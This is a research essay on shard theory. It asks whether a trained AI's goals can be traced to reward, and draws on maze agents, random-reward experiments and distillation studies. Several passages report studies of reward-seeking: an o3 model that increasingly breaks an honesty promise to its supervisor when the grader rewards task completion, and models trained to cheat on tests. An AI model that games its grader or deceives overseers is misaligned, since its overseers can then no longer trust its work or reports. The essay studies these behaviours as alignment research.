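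Resolution probably explains part of the difference. In the largest of the earlier mazes, each square was less than three pixels wide, and the line often vanished. Brown and Young's squares are 16 pixels wide, so shapes are much easier to make out. But resolution can't explain all of the difference, because the first agent Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in their simplified mazes also preferred the gem, although both objects were clearly visible.

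An agent's choice also depends on which colour channels it uses. Some of the agents that went to the yellow gem may have relied on the green channel, where a red line is invisible, so they couldn't have chosen the line for its shape. Brown and Young's mazes may have the opposite effect. Black objects are visible on their floor, so it can't be black. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as a dark cross in the green channel. An agent that used mainly that channel would go to crosses of either colour and appear to prefer shape.

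The choice of shapes also matters. In the fitted model, crosses are far stronger than red or blue, but diamonds are weaker than both. If Brown and Young had trained agents only on red diamonds, they would have reported that colour outweighs shape, even with the same network and learning algorithm.

The networks also differed, though both were convolutional. The earlier agents had 15 convolutional layers, while Brown and Young's had three, followed by a fully connected layer that holds about 98% of the network's weights. No experiment has changed the network while keeping the pictures the same, so it is unclear how much the difference in networks contributed.

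The conflicting results are therefore evidence against a fixed preference for shape or colour across convolutional networks. They also make the rival explanation harder to state, because which feature is more salient depends on the objects and how the designer draws them as well as on the network, as it did in Hermann and colleagues' pictures of circles and squares.

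## When training starts from a language model, what does reward add?

The maze agents started from random weights, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network that is already trained. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and usually then fine-tune it on example conversations. Before it receives its first reward, the model can already write programs, describe what a reward is and imitate many kinds of character. These abilities are part of the initialisation rather than a product of the rewards under study.

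The existence reading is therefore no longer trivial. Reward can create a tendency that the model didn't have, or select an existing one and make it more common. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how often the model behaved that way before the first reward. Even then the distinction isn't sharp, because reward can also combine old abilities into something new.

Policy gradients reinforce existing behaviours much more easily than they create new ones, since a model that almost never does something gets almost no reward for it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this point to motives, arguing that a reward function can only evaluate motives the model tries out.

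The selection reading can fail even when reward selects an existing tendency, because rival tendencies may have earned just as much reward. Geodesic extend their toy model to this case by including several possible motives for the same behaviour. Suppose a model initially wants to help the user in 6% of its attempts at a task and wants a high score in another 4%. Both motives always lead to success in training, and the other 90% of attempts fail. Under Geodesic's equations for smooth training, by the time the model succeeds 95% of the time, it wants to help in 81% of attempts and wants a high score in 14%. Swapping the starting shares swaps the final ones. The two training runs would look identical from outside, but the resulting models could behave very differently in a situation where helping the user and scoring well require different actions.

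The starting point matters less when one behaviour earns more reward than another. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating succeeds on all of them. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. At least in this example, the starting weights can delay the behaviour that reward favours, but they don't prevent it.

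### Training on random rewards

The best-known evidence that the starting model matters comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same question and the update favours those that score above the group's average. Normally a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao and colleagues replaced this rule with worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

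| An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for final answers | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random and wrong rewards almost never helped models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

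Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in its answer and then predicts its output, although it cannot run the program. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 95% after training on random rewards. Code reasoning improves accuracy in some models and reduces it in others. The last column of the table below gives the change in accuracy when the researchers made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

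| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

When Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used it in more than 99% of its answers within 20 training steps. In this case, reward determined the behaviour, but whether the behaviour helped depended on the starting model. Withholding reward from answers that contained Python removed the gain from the rule about boxed answers, but the rule that rewarded wrong answers still raised the model's score on MATH-500, so code isn't the whole explanation.

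Random rewards could hardly have favoured code, because answers with and without it were equally likely to earn 1. The likely cause is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they can shift the probability of each word. With a typical limit of 20%, once a word's probability is more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, further rewards no longer raise it, but penalties can still lower it. Once it is more than 20% below that value, only rewards can change it.

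For a word with a probability of 0.02, the upper clipping limit is 0.024, which is easy to reach. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit therefore affects a common word, and at that limit the remaining updates push its probability back up. As a result, random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably, and separate runs got better or worse by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper but attributed the effect to clipping in their February 2026 revision.

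In this experiment even the content reading fails, because code use grew although it was not correlated with reward. The growth still needed reinforcement events, since a reward that was always 0 changed nothing. So a tendency can be "downstream of past reinforcement events", as Pope and Turner's definition requires, even when the rewards contain no information about it. But writing code is a method, not a goal, so the result doesn't show that goals can grow this way. Much of the growth is attributed to a detail of the learning algorithm, which is neither reward nor architecture.

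### Had the model already seen the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested that random rewards may just have made Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall memorised MATH-500 answers more often. When they gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2% on a test published after its training, so it had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining.

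To test this, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. If Qwen gained from random rewards because it was good at mathematics, it should have gained on these problems too, but only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

This is strong evidence against a general improvement in reasoning. It is weaker evidence that memory explains everything, because long sums with many decimal places may also be a poor test of code reasoning in a model that can't run code. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, so its use of code seems to depend on familiar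 wording.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen and described particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it assumed that the answer had leaked for every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of the conclusion, since a model can also start getting a question right because it has switched to writing code.

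*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which focuses on the update rule, reports that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. The paper's training data probably didn't overlap with Qwen's, but this doesn't address Wu and colleagues' concern about leaked test questions.

Some of the gain may depend on the prompt rather than on code or memory. Wu and colleagues found that the chat format lowered the Qwen base models' scores, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only restored the performance it had without that format. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise that model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better after reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples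 in its prompt.

These explanations disagree about what was in the starting model, but in all of them reward brought out something already there. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control, which would also be useful for testing claims about shards. If a language model acquires the same preference from random rewards as from the real ones, the preference isn't evidence that reward selected it.

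### Traits that travel through scores

A shared starting point can also determine what one model picks up from another. For example, Tang and colleagues' student models picked up a teacher's favourite animal from sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It comes from distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's output, so it involves no rewards.

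Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights while the original weights stay fixed. The addition's capacity depends on a number called its rank. Before training, one of their Qwen models mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights removed the effect, as did most changes to the prompt. Without the system prompt from training, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. A shared starting model clearly isn't enough to produce the effect, and the learning method matters as well.

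*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a version that does use reward. A student model writes lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model scores each list by the probability it assigns to that list. The judge is a copy of the student that has been told, for example, to love elephants. The student receives only the scores and never sees any text from the judge. Kim and Choi then compare this student with a second one whose judge was told to love tigers.

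Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and had to discard two. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by more than chance could plausibly explain, after correction for the number of tests. The shifts were small. A typical one made the favoured animal's name about 7% more likely relative to the other's, and in several cases the animals the student named hardly changed. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed.

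To explain where the effect occurs, they calculate what a single update does. Let B be how much more probable the student finds "elephant" than "tiger", measured in logarithms. To a first approximation, one update changes it by

ΔB = α × Σ A(c) × k(c)

The sum runs over the student's lists, c. A(c) is the list's score relative to its group, and α is the learning rate. The last factor, k(c), is how much the list's log-probability would rise if the weights moved in the direction that most increases B. k(c) depends only on the student. Reinforcing a list with a high k also reinforces the preference for elephants, because the two depend on some of the same weights.

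Suppose a judge gives four lists relative scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If their k values in one student are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, multiplying each score by its k value and adding the results gives 0.8, and the student moves towards elephants. In a student where every k has the opposite sign, the same scores move it towards tigers by the same amount. If the k values are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, the sum is zero and the student moves towards neither. The scores come from the reward history and the k values come from the network, so predicting the change requires both.

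The equation gives only the first step, because k changes as the student learns, but it fits another of Kim and Choi's results. They detected no transfer from judges built on the other family of models. Those judges also had the animal preference and changed what the students wrote, but they favoured different lists.

For the syllable lists, reward went along with a tendency to contain letters from the animal's name. It never went along with an elephant in any of these runs. The preference is therefore traceable in the content sense only if a list of syllables can be similar to an elephant, which is an extreme form of the sunflower problem. Here k measures that similarity, as the fitted salience matrix did for Brown and Young's maze agents. Given k, the selection reading holds, because the difference between the judges' scores explains why one student moved towards elephants and the other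 towards tigers.

Animal preferences are harmless, but Kim and Choi got similar results with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some of those dispositions showed up in the students' answers.

### Does more reward produce a model that seeks reward?

The strongest evidence for reward's influence comes from a comparison within one training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They asked whether the model was pursuing what its users and developers wanted or what its grader (the automatic process that scores its work) would reward. In ordinary training, both aims lead to the same behaviour.

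Their method separates them by changing the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the grader's preferences drive the model's behaviour, each copy should follow the preference that its documents attribute to the grader. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no such descriptions to imitate.

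In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. Some copies believed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
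| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, which allow for how little a percentage can move once it is near 0 or 100. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. They found a weaker trend in the same direction across 14 programming tests, in which the authorities disagreed about matters of style such as single or double quotation marks. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either group and EU law. Training therefore seems to have increased the influence of beliefs about the grader in particular, rather than just making later versions better at using what they had learned from the documents.

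Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions both mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts.

The early version was already somewhat sensitive to the grader, so continued training strengthened an existing tendency. It is unclear where that tendency came from, because the early version had been through both pretraining and some reinforcement learning. The content reading holds almost by definition, because nothing correlates more closely with reward than the grader's approval.

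The selection reading is harder to judge because Højmark and colleagues don't report how often the graders rewarded bad work. If the graders sometimes did, reward favoured a model that followed them over one that pursued the developers' wishes. If they always rewarded what the developers wanted, both models would have earned the same reward, and the advantage Geodesic found for whichever motive started ahead could explain the trend.

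They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had been trained to cheat on its tests, where a model can please the grader without doing the task. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. Both started from the same weights, so this is better evidence that the choice of what to reward can change how much a model's behaviour depends on its grader's preference.

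The trend in o3 may not be general. The forum user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models had different developers, pretraining and rewards, so this result doesn't show which difference mattered. Højmark and colleagues' measure is also broader than Turner's idea of a reward optimiser, because it includes a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other aim.

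A theory of which traits spread would help to explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. One prediction is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

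Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, divided equally among its kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can benefit from 1,000 updates if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 updates if there are 1,000. A strategy that helps with every kind can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases. This suggests that more varied tasks favour general strategies, and *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with its toy model. If this is right, designers can influence a model's motives by varying its tasks, which would support a modest version of thesis 7. But they would be influencing only whether general or specialised strategies win, and which general strategy wins could still depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

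### The same reward under a different prompt

A reward's effect also depends on how the model interprets the rewarded act. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that rewarding open cheating made models behave worse in other situations too. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheats and is rewarded, but the cheating no longer conflicts with its instructions, and less bad behaviour carries over to other situations.

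A record of only the model's acts and their rewards would therefore omit the cause of the difference. The prompt is one of the situations the designer chooses, so it belongs to the reward schedule, and the remedy changes what the model learns by changing that schedule. This supports shard theory's claim that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the act, since a model that cheats with permission may be using different computations from one that cheats against orders.

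But the remedy can work only if the model already distinguishes permitted acts from forbidden ones. A maze agent with random weights has no such distinction for a prompt to use. The rewards explain why the model cheats, but what else it learns from cheating depends on associations it formed earlier. Højmark and colleagues add that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways, so designers don't yet have precise control over what else a model learns.

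### Why is architecture still untested?

None of these experiments varies the architecture alone. The versions of o3 came from a single run, so they presumably share one design. Qwen, Llama and OLMo models are all transformers, but they differ in both their pretraining text and the details of their design. Either difference could explain why random rewards help one family and not another.

The Qwen models offer weak evidence that training text matters more than size for how well a model uses code, though size is only one part of an architecture. The two math models differ in size but learned from the same text, and both use code well. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is about the same size as the larger math model, but it learned from different text and uses code badly.

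For a clean test, researchers would have to pretrain two different designs on the same text in the same order, then give both the same rewards. Even then, the two models would probably begin reinforcement learning with different habits, so a difference at the end could come from what each design had learned from the text or from how it responded to reward. Researchers could reduce this problem by fine-tuning both models before reinforcement learning until they showed the tendency being studied equally often. But pretraining takes far more compute than a 40-minute maze run, and a fair comparison would need several seeds for each design.

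## What would shard theory lose if goals could not be traced to reward?

Shard theory's claims depend on reward to different degrees. Some describe what a trained agent's goals are like, while others concern where the goals came from and whether a designer can choose them. Udell treated the origins of goals as central. In *Shard Theory*, he described the programme as an attempt to explain the systematic relationship between reinforcement schedules and learned values, and he wanted it to predict specific values before training. He also wrote that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out", though he thought the rival theories had little support either.

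### Which claims depend on tracing goals to reward?

The table sorts the main claims on Chan's list by the reading of reward traceability that each one needs.

| Claim | Reading it needs |
|---|---|
| An agent has several goals, each active only in some contexts | None |
| Most of those goals concern things in the world and not reward | None |
| Goals that plan ahead gradually take control of the agent | None |
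| Past reward shaped how goals influence the agent's plans | Existence |
| People's values grew out of their rewards | Existence and content |
| Values depend little on architecture | Selection |
| Designers can reliably shape values through the schedule | Selection, by the schedule alone |
| Goal misgeneralisation needn't be a problem for alignment | Selection, by the schedule alone |

Shard theory's claim that agents develop several goals would survive. Turner later said that the maze-solving mouse network gave him the evidence he had lacked that real systems develop several situational shards. That evidence came from moving the cheese and altering the network's activity, so it would stand even if the cheese channels turned out to have existed before the first reward. The claim that agents don't pursue reward itself might even be stronger, because if agents with the same rewards end up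 with different goals, the reward function is a poor description of those goals.

One commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* kept roughly these parts of the theory and rejected most of what shard theorists had concluded about alignment. The commenter thought the theory describes current language models fairly well, since these models don't maximise a single objective or treat reward as their aim. But the commenter expected both to change by default as models become more intelligent and start to reflect on their own goals.

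If only these claims were left, little would distinguish shard theory from similar theories. Chan contrasted it with subagent models, which also divide an agent into parts with different aims but allow evolution to build in some of those aims. A researcher who had published such a model replied that it already included competing bids, with reinforcement affecting which one wins. Another critic wrote that almost none of shard theory's true claims were original. Turner rejected the similar complaint that the theory just restates the common view of networks as sets of heuristics. He thought the interesting part was how intelligence gets built up from smaller shards and how those shards develop. Losing the account of how shards form would therefore weaken the theory most.

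Chan's objections to theses 6 and 7 concern this account. He accepted that an agent can get stuck if it explores too little, but expected pretraining, imitation of people and rewards for curiosity to prevent this in most cases. He also thought that training and testing on many tasks would remove idiosyncratic values, unless the agent was hiding them. If he is right, value formation is less path dependent than shard theorists expect. Goals would then be easier to predict from reward, but the prediction would often be that the agent seeks reward.

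Turner disagreed with this kind of argument. He imagined a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not biology and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because armed wolves would be fitter. The gunsmith hasn't considered whether any series of mutations would produce a rifle. Turner argued that predicting which goal forms likewise requires knowing how training changes the network as well as what reward favours. This is a good answer to Chan, but it applies equally to thesis 7, because a designer who knows only the schedule doesn't know how training will change a particular network.

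Chan said he was confused about architecture. Different designs reach similar abilities at similar sizes, but many researchers think networks need particular inductive biases to develop human-like values. His own examples from modular addition also suggested that design matters. He expected future systems to combine large transformers in new ways, which might affect values more than today's differences do. Evidence that current architectures produce similar values would therefore be only partly reassuring.

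Chan agreed in principle with thesis 7, that some sequence of situations and rewards would reliably produce the values a designer wants, but he expected that sequence to be hard to find. Besides the effect of random seeds, he mentioned that an agent's values might change unpredictably when its abilities grow quickly. He considered the question mainly empirical and asked for concrete proposals and experiments.

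The claim about goal misgeneralisation depends on thesis 7. Shard theorists hope that a reward function that doesn't fully capture what designers want can still produce an agent with good values, because the agent's departures from the reward can offset the reward's flaws. Designers can rely on this only if they can predict both the flaws and the departures.

Udell's more modest hope would be less vulnerable. He suggested that if an agent acquires a few human values among many alien ones, the human values will bargain for a share of what the agent brings about, and that even a small share of the future would be worth a great deal. This requires only that a rewarded proxy reliably gains some influence, so it could be true even if the seed determined how much. But in some of the yellow-line agents, any influence from the second colour was too weak to detect, and a shard that weak may not secure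 any share.

### Can the definition be wrong?

Pope and Turner define shards as products of past reinforcement, so a goal-like circuit with another origin isn't a shard. The claim that the goal-like circuits in real agents are shards could still be false, but testing it requires specifying whether it covers all of those circuits, most of them, or the most influential ones. Chan noted in 2022 that there was no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent.

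Widening the definition of a reinforcement event could protect the claim, but calling something a shard would then tell us nothing about reward. Udell treats supervised learning as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs don't affect what it sees next. On this usage, pretraining consists of reinforcement events, so a goal that a language model picked up from its training text is a shard, but so is every other circuit that training has changed. The narrower definition used here, in which a reinforcement event requires a reward, at least leaves open whether a language model's goals are shards.

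*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) takes a middle position. It proposes that human values are mainly concepts that people learn from language by unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without rewards. In this account, reinforcement and associations with basic reward signals then help to connect those concepts to behaviour. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. If the general idea is right, though, reward helps to explain why someone acts on a value but not where the underlying concept came from. Similarly, a language model might learn the concept of honesty in pretraining, and reward might then give that concept influence over its behaviour.

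Udell also pointed out that people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any fresh punishment. This is hard to explain on his account. He suggested that shards might influence which memories the brain's predictive learning works on, strengthening themselves or weakening competing shards. He admitted that this was underexplained, and thought that confusions like this one might well falsify the theory.

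To test whether goal-like circuits are shards, researchers would first have to find the circuits without consulting the training record, or they might notice only the ones that fit it. They would also have to set a standard of similarity in advance, to prevent stories like the one about sunflowers. One team could then describe the goals of 20 agents, and a second team, given only the descriptions and the agents' reward histories, could try to match them. Random matching would get one right on average. If the agents had trained on different schedules and the second team got 15 right, that would support the content reading. Testing the selection reading would require agents that shared a schedule and differed only in their seeds.

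An agent that already prefers gems will collect rewards for gems, so the second team could infer the preference from the agent's later history, whatever had caused it. The team should therefore see only the history from before the preference appeared. Even then, a match would show only that early history predicts the goal, and researchers would have to delete or add reinforcement events to show that it causes the goal. It would count against the claim if the matches were no better than chance, or if many circuits had targets that resembled nothing in their agent's history.

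### The dispute over human values

Shard theorists have already faced a version of this problem about humans. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits are learned from scratch and that the cortex starts out "locally" random, meaning that genes may set its overall layout but the detailed connections within each region begin more or less at random. In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that this made shard theory a "blank slate" theory, in conflict with evidence that human values are heritable.

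Behaviour geneticists usually interpret heritability, a number between 0 and 1, as the share of the differences in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. He put the figure for political values at about 0.4. He also pointed out that heritability often increases with age, for example from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood for intelligence. He took shard theory to imply that it should instead fall as experience accumulates.

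Fuentes and Bird (2022) reject the usual interpretation of heritability. They describe it as a correlation that doesn't measure the relative influence of nature and nurture or how much variation genes explain. In the invented maze experiment, the schedule's share of the variance depended on which schedules the researcher compared. Similarly, a heritability of 0.4 for political values doesn't mean that 40% of anyone's politics existed before their first reward. But a correlation between genes and values still needs an explanation, and shard theory's defenders have offered two.

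Genes could influence what people value by shaping the brain's reward circuitry. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain informed shard theory, believes that the cortex learns from scratch and finds the evidence for heritability from twin studies convincing. He sees no conflict, because an innate reward function guides the learning. Genes can affect what a person finds rewarding about a particular river or neighbour without there being a separate gene for liking each one. People with similar reward functions will tend to end up with similar lives, but this takes time, so heritability should rise with age. In his example, a sheltered child with an innate leaning towards authoritarianism can't become an authoritarian until they come across the arguments for it. Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of reward function could produce that leaning.

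Turner proposed that genes may also change how the brain learns. Mathematical ability is heritable, though evolution presumably didn't build mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead adjust the learning settings or the random initial wiring of the regions that usually end up doing mathematics. He expected heritable biases to have similar explanations.

Shard theory loses more under some of these answers than under others. If genes act through reward circuitry, reward is still the source of values, and people differ because they find different things rewarding. If genes act through learning settings and early wiring, two people with identical rewards could end up with different values. In an artificial network, those factors would belong to the learning algorithm, the architecture and the initialisation. Turner's reply therefore defends the assumption about the cortex by conceding much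 of what thesis 6 denies. Byrnes compares the cortex to a convolutional network, which has plenty of large-scale structure before it learns anything, and thinks the genome biases parts of the cortex towards learning particular kinds of pattern.

I think the replies succeed against Miller, since a theory of how genes influence values needn't say how much they do. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included, and said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. But if the theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, a heritability study can't support it either. To make it testable again, shard theorists would have to say in advance by which route genes influence particular values. They might predict, for example, that a gene linked to a love of juice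 works by making sugar more rewarding, and that it has no effect on people who can't taste sweetness.

Human evidence may never clearly separate the effects of reward from those of brain structure, because the same genome specifies both the reward circuitry and the network that learns from it. When asked whether a person with a dog's brain would grow up to have different values, a defender of shard theory said yes, because the brain would generate different reinforcement signals and have different abilities. That explanation doesn't apply to two equally capable networks whose rewards come from the same program. If they pursue different goals, either their architectures or starting weights shaped those goals directly, or the networks acted differently and so received different rewards. Researchers can check which by training both networks on the same recorded history.

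### How much would have to change?

If the seed often determines which of several rewarded proxies an agent pursues, as it did for the yellow-line agents, shard theory would need a qualification. The schedule would still determine which goals are possible and how likely each one is, but thesis 7 would have to be weakened from a reliable result to good odds. Designers could respond by training several agents and keeping one that turned out well. If half of all runs produce the intended goal, five runs give a 97% chance of at least one success. But this works only if the designer can afford the extra runs and has a test that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, which is easy enough with mazes but very expensive with a large language model.

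Shard theory would need to be revised if architecture changed the mapping from training to goals in a way that someone who knows the network's design could work out. Reward would still build the shards, but no one could derive an agent's values from its reinforcement alone, and the theory would have to drop its claim of architecture independence. The revised theory might look like Brown and Young's model, which needs a fitted salience matrix as well as the training history. Shard theory doesn't explain where such a matrix comes from. If architecture changed the mapping in ways that nobody could predict, thesis 7 would fail completely, although agents might still have several context-dependent goals.

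Shard theory would have to be abandoned as an account of where goals come from if many agents acquired goals whose targets never accompanied reward. Those goals would also have to be strong enough to guide competent behaviour and remain unexplained by any measure of similarity fixed beforehand. The closest cases so far don't meet these conditions, since code reasoning is a method rather than a goal and the animal preferences of Kim and Choi's students shifted only slightly.

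Shard theory could fail in another way for language models, because a model might bring a goal from pretraining that later rewards neither built nor strengthened. I would count this as a limit on the theory's scope and not a refutation, since the theory could still be right about the goals that reward does build. But the limit would matter a lot in practice if the inherited goals had the most influence.

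### Would a curriculum carry over to another model?

Shard theory's practical promise is a training curriculum, a planned sequence of situations and rewards that gives an agent the values its designers want. Turner sketched one in 2022 for an AI that values diamonds. The designers start with a pretrained network that already has the concept of a diamond. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. They then set it increasingly hard tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, where each success brings it near a diamond. Every task strengthens the diamond-shard, whereas the agent's chess skill improves mainly when it plays chess.

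The penalties are meant to let reward select among concepts, but they can rule out only the alternatives that the designers think of. For the rest, Turner relied on the network, expecting the updates to build on the concept of a diamond because the network would represent it strongly and have few other concepts that separated the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. A different network might have different concepts. He suggested that designers could look inside the network for the features that a diamond activates, and adjust the scenarios until only the diamond feature gave the right answer. That seems sensible to me, but it produces a curriculum fitted to one network.

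The earlier example with two features shows how this could mislead a designer who wants an agent that seeks lines. The designer tests a curriculum of yellow lines on the network with the higher shape gain. The trained agent picks a yellow gem over a red line only 5% of the time, so the curriculum appears to work. In the network with the higher colour gain, the same curriculum produces an agent that picks the gem 95% of the time. Adding a stage that rewards approaching red lines lowers these figures to 2% and 27%. The extra stage looks like a waste of computation on the first network, where it improves the result by only three points, but it improves the result by 68 points on the second.

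Turner expected lessons from today's networks to carry over to more capable ones. He guessed, mostly from intuition, that current networks late in training would resemble far more capable ones early in training. Pope then pointed him to evidence that image classifiers with different architectures learn their examples in much the same order, and that stronger ones learn the same examples first and then learn more. This is encouraging, but the order in which a network learns examples doesn't show which of two features it uses when both give the right answer on every example. The shared order also disappeared on artificial datasets built for the same research.

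Nate Soares, an alignment researcher and critic of the proposal, doubted that the curriculum would work even on the model it was written for. He expected the agent to pick up many related goals, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds, and expected tasks that demand real thought to add goals about thinking. Turner replied that such goals could coexist with the diamond-shard without replacing it, and regarded forming the right shard as a research problem rather than a fatal flaw. Soares's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a capable agent will eventually reflect on its conflicting goals, and what it ends up valuing may depend on small details of how it resolves them. If so, a curriculum might produce the same shards in two models and still lead to different final values.

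Developers who can afford only one training run of their largest model can't measure how much its goals depend on the random seed. They can repeat the curriculum on smaller models, using several seeds and more than one architecture, and add training situations wherever the results differ. If the same goals form in all the small models, the developers still won't know whether the curriculum determined those goals or the small models shared a bias that the large one lacks.
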